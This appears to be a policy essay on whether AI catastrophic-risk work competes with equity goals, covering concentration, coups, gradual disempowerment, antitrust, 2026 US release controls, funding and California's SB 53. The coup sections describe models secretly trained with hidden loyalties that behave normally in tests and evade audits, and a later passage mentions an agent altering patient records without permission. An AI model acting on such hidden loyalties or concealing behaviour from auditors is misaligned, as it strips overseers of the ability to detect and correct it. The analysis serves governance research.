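The equity-first worry is about the power companies gain through ordinary business. Suppose a hospital group rents servers from a large cloud company and uses that company's AI model because it comes with the contract. Staff adapt their work to the model, and programmers build the booking and billing systems around it. The company then raises the price by 30% at renewal, and the hospitals pay because moving everything elsewhere would cost even more.

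*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a paper on human rights in the European Union, traces such dependence to control of the whole chain, from compute and data to the software through which people use AI. Workers, small firms and governments also find this dependence hard to escape. The paper's remedy is *contestability*, people's ability to understand a decision, negotiate its terms, change provider or have someone review it. The number of competitors is a poor measure of contestability. If five banks buy credit scoring from five different companies and all refuse the same applicant without explanation, the applicant has gained nothing from the competition.

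Having many competitors can also raise costs. Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion and serving each customer costs $20 a year. One company with 100 million customers spends $30 per customer in the first year. Five companies that each train a model and serve 20 million customers spend $70 per customer. Markets with costs like these tend towards monopoly. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a RAND analysis that found this tendency in the market for foundation models. Governments often handle natural monopolies, such as power grids, by regulating prices and access, which might help the hospitals more than a break-up would.

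### Seizing a state

A coup has always needed many soldiers to follow orders and many officials to keep working, and any of them can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could make their cooperation unnecessary, even in established democracies.

The most direct way to concentrate power with AI is for a head of state to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state. Each replacement can look reasonable, since a drone costs less than a pilot and no pilot dies if it crashes. Once AI systems have replaced enough of the army, the head of state can order it to arrest the legislature, and too few people remain in the chain of command to stop the arrests.

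The leaders of an AI company could instead train a model to serve them secretly while it behaves normally in tests. Armies and ministries would buy it without knowing about its hidden loyalty. If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, that loyalty could pass from one generation of models to the next. A small group with sole access to the best AI might also be able to start without control of an army, using the AI to plan, persuade, design weapons and break into rivals' computers until the group was strong enough to take over.

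*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a sensible standard for such scenarios. Concentration alone is not a catastrophe, so anyone who predicts that it will lead to one should explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. Davidson and colleagues do well on the second point, because people's refusal to cooperate is one of the main things that stop coups, and automation removes it. But legislators and generals might not let one person command an automated army, since they have obvious reasons to object early. They would have less chance to object to a group that built its advantage inside a company or a secret agency.

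None of this requires an AI system to malfunction. Technical work that makes models more obedient could even make this particular danger worse.

### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but largely because they need people to run them. Pay for work has stayed at around 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI does most jobs better and more cheaply, firms that keep human staff will lose to firms that don't. Unless governments redistribute on an unprecedented scale, households will then have less to spend, and businesses will have less reason to make what people want.

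AI could also make the state less dependent on its citizens. Governments funded by their citizens' taxes need those citizens to be educated and productive. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would need the companies instead. Its police and army would no longer consist of people who might refuse orders, and AI might draft and interpret laws too complicated for citizens to challenge. These changes would reinforce one another, because richer AI companies could lobby for rules that let them replace more people, while workers could no longer threaten to strike.

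Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may live comfortably but no longer decide much. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs, which could end in extinction.

The closest real example is the *rentier state*, which lives on income such as oil revenue and tends to be less responsive to its citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can outlast the incentives that helped create them. Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its army and courts, so it tests only part of the argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Recent progress makes that assumption more plausible. The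 idea that voters would do nothing while their votes still counted is less plausible, although Kulveit and colleagues reply that the same pressures would weaken people's ability to coordinate.

In this scenario there may be no dominant company or dictator to remove. Breaking up the largest companies could even lead firms and governments to replace people faster, because competition pushes them to do it.

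### What each remedy does

The table compares the main proposals by their likely effect on how many actors have AI that could cause a catastrophe and on how powerful the strongest of those actors is.

| Proposal | Number of dangerous actors | Power of the strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for a few closely supervised developers | Falls | Rises, both for the developers and for whoever grants the licences |
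| A single international project | Falls to one, if members can stop everyone else | Rises most, because no rival is comparable |
| An agreement between rivals to pause | Stops growing while the pause lasts | Stays level, or rises if the agreement shuts out newcomers |
| Breaking up dominant companies | Rises if each part can build frontier models | Falls |
| Open weights | Rises most | Falls, at least relative to those who can run the models |
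| Public compute and publicly owned models | Rises slightly | Falls, unless the government becomes the strongest actor |
| Government purchases from several suppliers | Stays about the same | Falls |

People who mainly fear misuse or a race tend to favour licences, a single project or a pause, while those who fear domination usually prefer the other four options. People who put catastrophe first also disagree among themselves, because someone who fears an engineered pandemic wants few developers and someone who fears a coup wants more than one.

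The risk of concentrated power is clearest in a single joint project. It would end the race between its members, but anyone who took control of it would have no rival of similar strength. If every member's army used the project's models, a hidden loyalty in those models could affect all of the armies.

Buying from several suppliers is probably more useful, and Davidson and colleagues recommend it for critical government systems. If three independent companies each supply a third of an army's drones, a company that has secretly made its software obey it controls only a third of them. This approach needs perhaps three to five strong developers, which people who worry about proliferation might also tolerate. It wouldn't satisfy writers who put equity first, because a hospital can depend as much on five similar companies as on one. They would also want the companies to be required to explain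 decisions and let customers leave.

### When rivals agree to slow down

If a few developers remain, they could reduce the danger of a race by agreeing to slow down together. American antitrust law makes that risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements by the *rule of reason*, weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. But they usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal *per se*, so good intentions are no defence. An agreement not to build or release a model looks much like a restriction of output.

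Felstead examines a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in 2023. When a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and alerts the other developers, who pause work on similar models. Work resumes once investigators have analysed the danger and adequate precautions are in place. The legal risk depends on how the developers commit to pausing.

| Form of commitment | Antitrust risk |
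|---|---|
| Each developer decides independently, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract with one another | High, because it resembles an agreement to restrict output |
| Each signs with the same auditor and pauses when anyone's model fails | Uncertain, though objective tests and an independent auditor would help |
| A law requires the pause | None |

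A minimum price for safer models would also be risky, even if it paid for safety research. OpenAI promises in its charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI. Felstead thinks OpenAI could break the law if it turned this promise into an agreement with the rival.

Felstead proposes clearer guidance from regulators and *safe harbours*, which are legal protections for specified kinds of cooperation, modelled on existing laws for joint research and information sharing. Guidance alone would probably not reassure the companies, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue. An overly broad safe harbour would rightly worry equity-first writers, because three leading companies could describe any delay to a cheaper product as a safety pause. Congress could limit the protection to pauses that follow a published test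 failure, have an end date and apply equally to newcomers.

A legal requirement avoids the antitrust problem and takes the decision away from the companies. But it gives the power to whoever enforces it, and events in the United States in 2026 show how much that matters.

### Washington takes control of releases

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" for frontier models. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that a group led by the National Security Agency was to work out how developers would give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release. The order stated that it imposed no licensing requirement.

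Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Fable 5. Anthropic had to withdraw both models from the public until 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that a warning from Amazon that someone had got past the safeguards apparently triggered the ban. The government had not used a formal testing process or agreed thresholds, and it was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military contracts, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was protecting the public or punishing the company.

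On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners it had disclosed to officials. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July. By early August the administration had reportedly finished the framework, which it refused to publish.

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing, whatever the administration calls them. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article for Lawfare, reports that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to the British government's testers and to the many countries that rely on what those testers publish.

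The Center for American Progress is progressive and critical of the president, but people with different politics share the concern. Before the June order, the free-market James Madison Institute warned that any regulatory choke point would become a political tool for later administrations. J. Benton Heath explained in Just Security that the government could not lawfully impose mandatory licensing without statutory authority, and that courts would block an attempt. Calling the framework voluntary avoids that problem for the government, but a company that complies out of fear has no formal decision to appeal. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, saw the episode as more evidence that everyone involved needed stable rules.

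Power over releases moved from the companies to the White House, and Congress had little part in it. Anthropic and OpenAI lost control of when to release their models but kept the models themselves. OpenAI's chosen partners got GPT-5.6 at least twelve days before their competitors. Foreign users lost access to Anthropic's models, and their governments had no formal say. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explains that the framework leaves out open models, so their developers, including Chinese ones, may have gained. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) had warned in June that the restrictions could help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad.

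These measures kept three strong models from most users for two or three weeks. If the flaw in Anthropic's safeguards was serious, the delay may have been worth the disruption, and Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But restricting release also widens the gap between insiders and everyone else, which is one of the conditions Davidson and colleagues fear. Conner imagines an administration secretly giving its own party, but not the other, early access to a new model before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would find it hard to detect under a secret framework.

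The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, took a different approach. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for developers of frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
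2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalised self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

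The accord does more to address the risk that a model is dangerous than the risk that its owner misuses it. An auditor who checks alignment might find a model's hidden loyalty, but none of the accord's four layers specifically restricts what a chief executive or a president may do with a model that works as intended. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. An agreement on how to test models would probably be legal under the rule of reason in antitrust law. But if the companies agreed to pause, the accord would give them little protection from antitrust claims, because it is not a law.

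### Limiting the strongest without arming everyone

Some proposals would restrain the strongest actors without giving dangerous models to many more people. Conner wants Congress to consider a clear but temporary presidential power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Congress could also have one agency set the danger thresholds, another run the tests and a third decide who gets early access. A president who wanted to favour a friendly company would then have to corrupt several agencies. Judges could hear evidence about dangerous flaws in private, so that disclosure doesn't help attackers.

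*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) applies the separation of powers to AI more widely. It favours competing lines of development, public AI infrastructure and oversight bodies that can demand evidence, but recommends handling catastrophic risk centrally. This division is sensible because a local mistake with a pathogen, unlike one with a chatbot, doesn't stay local. The design assumes a liberal democracy, so it offers little guidance for China. It would also be weaker in a country where one party controlled the presidency, the legislature and the courts.

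Rules about release don't restrict what a developer does with a model before release, when the developer's advantage over everyone else is greatest. Davidson and colleagues therefore want enforceable rules against misuse inside AI companies, and audits for secret loyalties. An outside auditor could check who had given the strongest models which tasks, and whether anyone, including the chief executive, could switch off the safeguards. Better records would also help with accidents such as the Hugging Face attack. Secret loyalties are harder to find because a model trained to conceal one may pass every test, so auditors would need to see how the company trained the model as well as how it behaves.

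It also matters who receives the auditor's report. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta and can therefore choose its directors, so an audit that goes only to Meta's board is a weak check on him. Also sending the report to a regulator and a legislative committee would make the check stronger.

Shared ownership is more ambitious. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) builds on the work of the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who documented fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users managed together, some for centuries. These arrangements tended to last when it was clear who could use the resource, users helped make the rules, and penalties increased with the seriousness of the offence.

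A commons of this kind differs from open weights because its members can exclude people. If fifty universities own a computing cluster and one researcher uses it to attack a hospital, the universities can suspend the researcher's access, which nobody can do once someone has downloaded a model. Shared ownership can therefore give many people a say over powerful AI without giving a copy to anyone who wants one.

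Data cooperatives and Europe's public supercomputers already work partly this way, but no commons has produced a frontier model. Garrido-Merchán lists free-riding and a shortage of compute among the main obstacles. If forty countries split the cost of a $1 billion training run equally, each pays $25 million, and a country that expects to get the model anyway can save that money by staying out. Limiting access to members would discourage this, but contributions would then have to rise with national income to avoid shutting out the poorest countries again.

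### Whether defence keeps pace with attack

Much of the dispute over how many actors should hold strong models depends on the factual question of whether defenders gain as much from them as attackers do. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 holders attempts a serious attack each year and that half the attempts succeed. With ten holders, there is one successful attack every 200 years on average. With 10,000 holders, there are five a year. To return to one every 200 years, better defences would have to cut the success rate from 50% to 0.05%. In general, wider access leads to more successful attacks unless the success rate falls as fast as the number of holders rises.

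Society might be able to bear five attacks a year if each one shut down a company's network for a week, but not if each one started a pandemic. In cybersecurity, the Hugging Face and Firefox cases give conflicting evidence about whether attackers or defenders gain more, though defenders who install fixes quickly may well keep up. In biology, where defences take years to build, it is safer to assume that attackers would gain more.

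If attack has the advantage, limiting strong models to a few trusted actors, as writers who expect this often recommend, would also give those few an advantage over everyone else. A government six months ahead, for example, might disable its rivals' defences before they caught up. If defence has the advantage, wide access is safer and the leader can do less with its lead. Spending on defence, such as faster security fixes for hospitals and better screening of DNA orders, is therefore unusually valuable, because it reduces the danger both from many attackers and from one dominant actor. It would do little about gradual disempowerment, which can happen without an attack.

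## Money, attention and expertise

Better defences need money, political attention and skilled people, as does nearly everything else that either side wants. Many equity-first writers argue that catastrophic risk gets more than its fair share of all three. However, the three are scarce in different ways. A donor can double a budget in a day, but a parliament has a limited number of sitting days, and training someone to test a frontier model takes years.

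### The distraction claim

*Big bang, low bar* examines a 2023 editorial in which the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee also warned that exaggerated fears of extinction must not distract policymakers.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes one version of the claim as a causal chain in which talk of extinction brings hype and investment to AI, and these distract people from the harm AI does now. Both steps are open to doubt. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment and for much of the fear, and more investment might bring more scrutiny of present harms.

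A more direct version of the argument is that people can only worry about so much, so fear of extinction leaves less concern for bias or lost jobs. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

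Three treatment groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about existential risks, another about immediate harms and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings.

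| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
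| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a change. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three of those would pass the usual 5% test by chance.

Six of the seven changes for immediate harm are positive, though they should be negative if the headlines distracted people. The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which only just misses the 5% significance threshold. The fall did not reappear in Study 3, which had more participants and asked each of them about every outcome instead of one per category. The Study 2 result is a reason for some caution, but overall this is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about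 present harm. Participants in Study 3 also thought immediate harms were much more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

Later researchers have mostly tested which messages persuade people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that jobs and children mobilised people most and existential risk least. In the summer of 2026 the polling firm Engagious ran focus groups with liberal and conservative men and women, and reported that one argument for safety rules worked with all four groups (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). The argument began with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, went on to the Hugging Face attack, and ended with catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to show how the whole public would react, but this result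 fits the idea that concern about one kind of harm can increase concern about the other.

### Legislatures, newsrooms and research agendas

A survey experiment can't show how committees, editors and young researchers choose between the two kinds of harm when time and money are limited. A respondent can rate both nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee with twelve hearings a year has to choose a topic for each, and an editor with one AI reporter has to choose a story. Young researchers take up some topics because grants are available.

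Concern doesn't reliably change what people want from government either. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts that transformative AI would arrive at dates between 2026 and 2060. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that earlier dates made people slightly more worried about their jobs but didn't significantly change their views on government safety nets.

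The opposing argument is that diversion happens inside institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. On this account, the public may worry about biased hiring as much as ever while officials spend their time writing tests for bioweapons. The best example is the Bletchley summit, whose closing agenda left out equity.

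But other policymakers at the time addressed both concerns. President Biden's executive order on AI came out two days before that summit and covered discrimination, privacy and workers as well as dangerous models. By 2026, the New Delhi and Geneva meetings had moved so far towards access that writers who put catastrophic risk first had more reason to complain of neglect. Each summit's agenda seems to depend heavily on who convenes it, so priorities can change from one to the next.

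Expert opinion hasn't settled on one agenda either. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts picked the three risks out of 24 that worried them most over the five years to 2030. They picked weapons and cyberattacks 26.8% of the time, the concentration of power 23.5% and disinformation 22.1%. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5%.

Donors can pay for newsrooms to expand their coverage. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reports that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement is funding coverage of AI. Such grants need not displace other coverage if they pay for new reporters, but they do if they pay existing reporters to change subject. Readers could hardly tell which had happened.

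### What each side's money counts

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Its commitments to AI safety, security and training new people rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Recipients will spend some of the committed money over several years.

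Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders that together expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Many entries are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give through one another. The total includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which by 1 November had not published a list of the AI resilience grants it described in June. The foundation's programme also covers AI's effects on young people, so not all of it concerns catastrophe. Even so, the total is far above the $100 million a year that Shulman and Thornley gave as an upper limit. Part of the case for putting catastrophe first is that hardly anyone funds this work, and that claim is now much weaker.

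The best-known fund on the fair distribution side is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes a five-year programme averaging $100 million a year. The programme is mainly for Americans and covers the arts, work, democracy, education and security, so only part of the money is for fair distribution. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists the first pooled awards, made in May 2026, as $8 million for named organisations, including $500,000 for the AI Now Institute, and $10 million for an open call.

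The ratio of $1.85 billion to $100 million doesn't measure the imbalance between the two goals, because one figure covers a whole field and the other a single programme. Unions, human rights funders and development agencies also pay for equity work, and nobody has added up what they spend. Coefficient Giving recently approved $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which also has other income. A grant that large suggests that safety groups can plan on a scale that equity groups can't.

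Governments spend much less on testing than philanthropists spend on safety. In its research budgets, the UK's science and technology department gives the AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). The department says this will maintain current operations, though inflation will reduce what the money buys.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) says Congress allocated it $10 million for 2026. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts its funding at $11 million and the 2027 request at $28 million. The think tank IFP puts its operating budget at $15 million and estimates that it needs at least $84 million a year to do the work the administration has assigned it. CAISI's duties include promoting American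 AI abroad, so even this budget isn't purely for preventing catastrophe.

The same request shows that trade-offs can hurt bystanders. It would add $17 million for CAISI while ending a $175 million programme that helps smaller manufacturers. The House wants to keep that programme. Congress was still negotiating in November, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

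The largest funding figures for AI access in the Global South are targets, not money received. Guterres proposed a $3 billion fund, and African governments proposed one of $60 billion. *Financing the AI Triad* (2026), an Oxford white paper, warns that governments and technology firms have announced large commitments with unclear governance and poor coordination. Actual aid is small. Information and communications technology gets barely 2% of the aid meant to help poorer countries trade, according to an OECD figure cited in Arab News' *How developing countries can make the most of AI*.

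### Does money for safety come out of money for the poor?

Coefficient Giving is a useful test because it funds both AI safety and global health. In March, its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) acknowledged "some zero-sum budget decisions" between its funds, but said nearly all had larger budgets for 2026. It increased its funding for GiveWell's recommendations to $175 million this year. By default, when it invests in AI or biosecurity companies, it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation to keep its policy grants independent of those companies. According to Manifund, such investments could total several hundred million dollars by the end of 2027, though the shares' future value is uncertain.

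So health funding hasn't fallen in absolute terms. It may still have grown less than it would have if AI had seemed less urgent, and we can't infer much about a government with a fixed budget from one rich funder in a boom.

Much more philanthropic money may be coming. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, which would be worth $100 billion if the company reached a value of $2 trillion. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake is worth about $130 billion. These are share values, and neither organisation has given away anything close to them. If Anthropic's fund reached $100 billion and paid out 5% a year, it would give $5 billion each year.

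Anthropic names AI's effects on jobs as one possible use for this money, so some of it may go to fair distribution. Equity-first writers would object that an AI company would be deciding who gets compensated for AI. Safety work would face a different problem, because much of its funding depends on the value of AI companies, as Chen (2026) points out in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*. Chen asks what would happen if that value fell by 80%.

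### Too few people

Coefficient Giving says that staff time, more than money, limits what it can do. Manifund's thirteen funders have about 140 full-time staff working on AI safety grants, or roughly $13 million of expected giving each. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimates that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would move over $30 million in the first year. (It is a recruitment post, so it has a reason to stress the shortage.)

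When safety groups are short of staff rather than money, an extra $10 million may sit unspent for months, and giving it to a labour rights group instead would do little harm to safety work. Hiring away a skilled person would do more. Labour lawyers and virologists rarely compete for the same job, but work on both goals requires people who can figure out how a model works and explain to a regulator what it does. The finding that 51% of authors with at least two papers had published on both fields' subjects suggests that many researchers could do either kind of work. AI companies outbid both sides, and some of the people Coefficient Giving tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year at one.

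Expertise is also of little use if decision-makers don't consult the office that has it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI, the main US office for overseeing frontier models, played only a peripheral part in the decisions to block Anthropic's models and delay OpenAI's in the summer of 2026.

The shortage is worse in poorer countries. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, notes that many countries have the political will to govern AI but lack the skills, institutions, infrastructure and finance to do so.

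### One million dollars and three ministries

Suppose a low-income country of 20 million people has an extra $1 million a year, and three ministries ask for it. The salaries and caseloads below are invented, and the health figure uses GiveWell's estimate of about $4,100 per death prevented by bed nets.

| Use | What it buys each year | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| AI evaluation | Ten specialists at $70,000 and $300,000 of rented compute | Users of public services, and people in other countries |
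| Data protection | Twenty-five inspectors and lawyers at $32,000 and $200,000 for court cases, enough to settle about 1,000 complaints | People whose data companies or agencies misuse |
| Health | Nets that prevent about 240 deaths | Mostly young children |

If the data protection office only settled complaints, the finance minister would have to value four settled complaints as highly as one life saved, which few ministers would do. But a single ruling against a lender that scores a million borrowers could change how the lender treats all of them. The case for inspectors is therefore strongest just before the launch of a large system such as a national digital identity scheme, and weaker in a country where few decisions are automated.

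The evaluation team could check the AI that ministries buy, which would have some value. To match the nets solely by reducing catastrophic risk, it would have to lower the chance of a disaster that kills half the population by about 1 in 40,000. That is a lot to expect from ten people with no authority over any frontier developer. If they did lower the worldwide risk, only about 1 in 400 of the people they protected would live in the country that funded the team.

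A minister who answers to that country's citizens should therefore choose health, or divide the money between health and data protection if a big public system is about to start. But for a foreign donor who counts everyone's life equally, the team breaks even at a reduction of about 1 in 17 million. This is a strong reason for rich countries to pay for evaluation in poor ones instead of urging them to find the money themselves. Ten neighbours could also share one team for $100,000 each, money that each country could otherwise have used to prevent about 24 deaths.

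The minister may not be able to hire ten specialists at any price. If the country has only six people who can do the job, some of them probably already guard the hospitals' computers or advise the data protection office. The evaluation team would then take staff from the other two bids even if a donor paid all its costs.

Writers on development finance mostly advise against trying to build a national AI industry. Grigorian (2026) argues in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that public debt leaves little room for costly industrial policy, but that countries can achieve better governance, which helps businesses use AI productively. Mohamed Shareef, a former minister in the Maldives, makes a similar case in GovInsider's *Everyone is betting on leapfrogging AI*. He thinks poorer countries can leap ahead in how they govern AI, and that the usual leapfrogging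 story does little to help someone "writing the actual budget line".

### Spending that serves both goals

Incident reporting is probably the cheapest investment that serves both goals. A nurse could use the same form to report a diagnostic system that misses disease in darker skin and an AI agent that altered patients' records without permission. But staff still have to choose which reports to investigate. If 20,000 reports arrive each year and ten analysts can investigate 200 each, they can cover one in ten. If they investigated only incidents that could cause mass casualties, the system would prioritize catastrophic risk over fair distribution. Reserving part of their time for frequent, smaller harms would prevent that.

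**Public evaluation capacity** can serve both goals because they share much of the cost. Once a government has secure computers, access to unreleased models and people who can run them, it can test both whether a model helps someone make a pathogen and whether it gives worse medical advice in Hausa than in English, though each set of tests needs different specialists to write it. CAISI's plans for its proposed increase mention cyber, chemical and biological threats and Chinese models, but not unequal performance, so the American version as planned would mostly serve the goal of reducing catastrophic risk.

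**Pandemic preparedness** has the broadest benefits. Coefficient Giving raised its biosecurity grants from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026. Its priorities are protective equipment, buildings that spread less disease, detection that works for unknown pathogens, and faster vaccines and treatments. All of these would help against natural outbreaks as well as engineered ones. Whether they help the poor depends on where they are, since respirators stored in Boston can't protect a nurse in Malawi in the first week of an outbreak. Paying for stockpiles and laboratories in poorer countries would improve fairness and help catch some outbreaks sooner.

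### How to measure displacement

Researchers could measure political attention by classifying what institutions produce. *Worldwide AI ethics* has already sorted 200 AI guidelines by whether they address short-term problems, long-term ones or both. Researchers could sort hearings, bills and news stories the same way, week by week, and see how the counts changed after shocks such as the extinction statement of May 2023 or the Hugging Face attack. If hearings on loss of control rose and hearings on discrimination fell, while the total number of AI hearings stayed level, that would be evidence that one topic had displaced the other. If the total grew, the extra time probably came from subjects other than AI. For newsrooms, the fairest comparison would be between outlets that won a grant for AI coverage and similar ones that applied and narrowly missed out.

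Research on funding lacks a database of individual grants that records the original donor, the purpose, the number of years and whether the recipient passed the money on. Without one, even simple totals go wrong. Manifund puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2025 at $409 million, apparently by adding two of Coefficient Giving's funds together, while the funder reports $351 million. With better records, researchers could check whether donors who started funding AI safety cut their other giving compared with similar donors who didn't.

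The new AI fortunes offer a way to test whether funding for AI safety comes at the expense of work on fairness. Anthropic has now sold shares to the public, and KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. If these donors would otherwise have kept the money, a grant to a safety laboratory takes nothing from a labour rights group. Researchers could use job histories to check whether safety institutes take staff from other causes, by counting how many of their evaluators came from consumer protection, public health or civil rights work and finding out whether anyone replaced them.

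## Domestic laws that both sides support

Equity and safety measures compete less for public money when AI companies do most of the work a law requires. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk. It also calls for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but that part takes effect only if the state budget funds it.

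Groups from both sides backed the bill. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists three co-sponsors: Economic Security California Action, which works on economic inequality; Encode, a youth-led group; and the Secure AI Project, which works on severe risks from AI. Other supporters included the Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, as well as the California Federation of Labor Unions, the service workers' union SEIU California and TechEquity Action. All eight registered opponents were business associations.

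A ninth association, the Chamber of Progress, argued that companies would have to prepare for "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms". Critics who want AI policy to focus on fairness rather than catastrophe often make a similar argument, but here the unions were on the opposite side from the Chamber.

### What developers must do

The safety duties apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without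 meaningful supervision, or escaping control.

The definition covers far smaller disasters than most writers who put catastrophic risk first have in mind, but it leaves out harm that builds up through many separate decisions. If a model helped a state agency wrongly reject a million benefit applications, the harm would not count.

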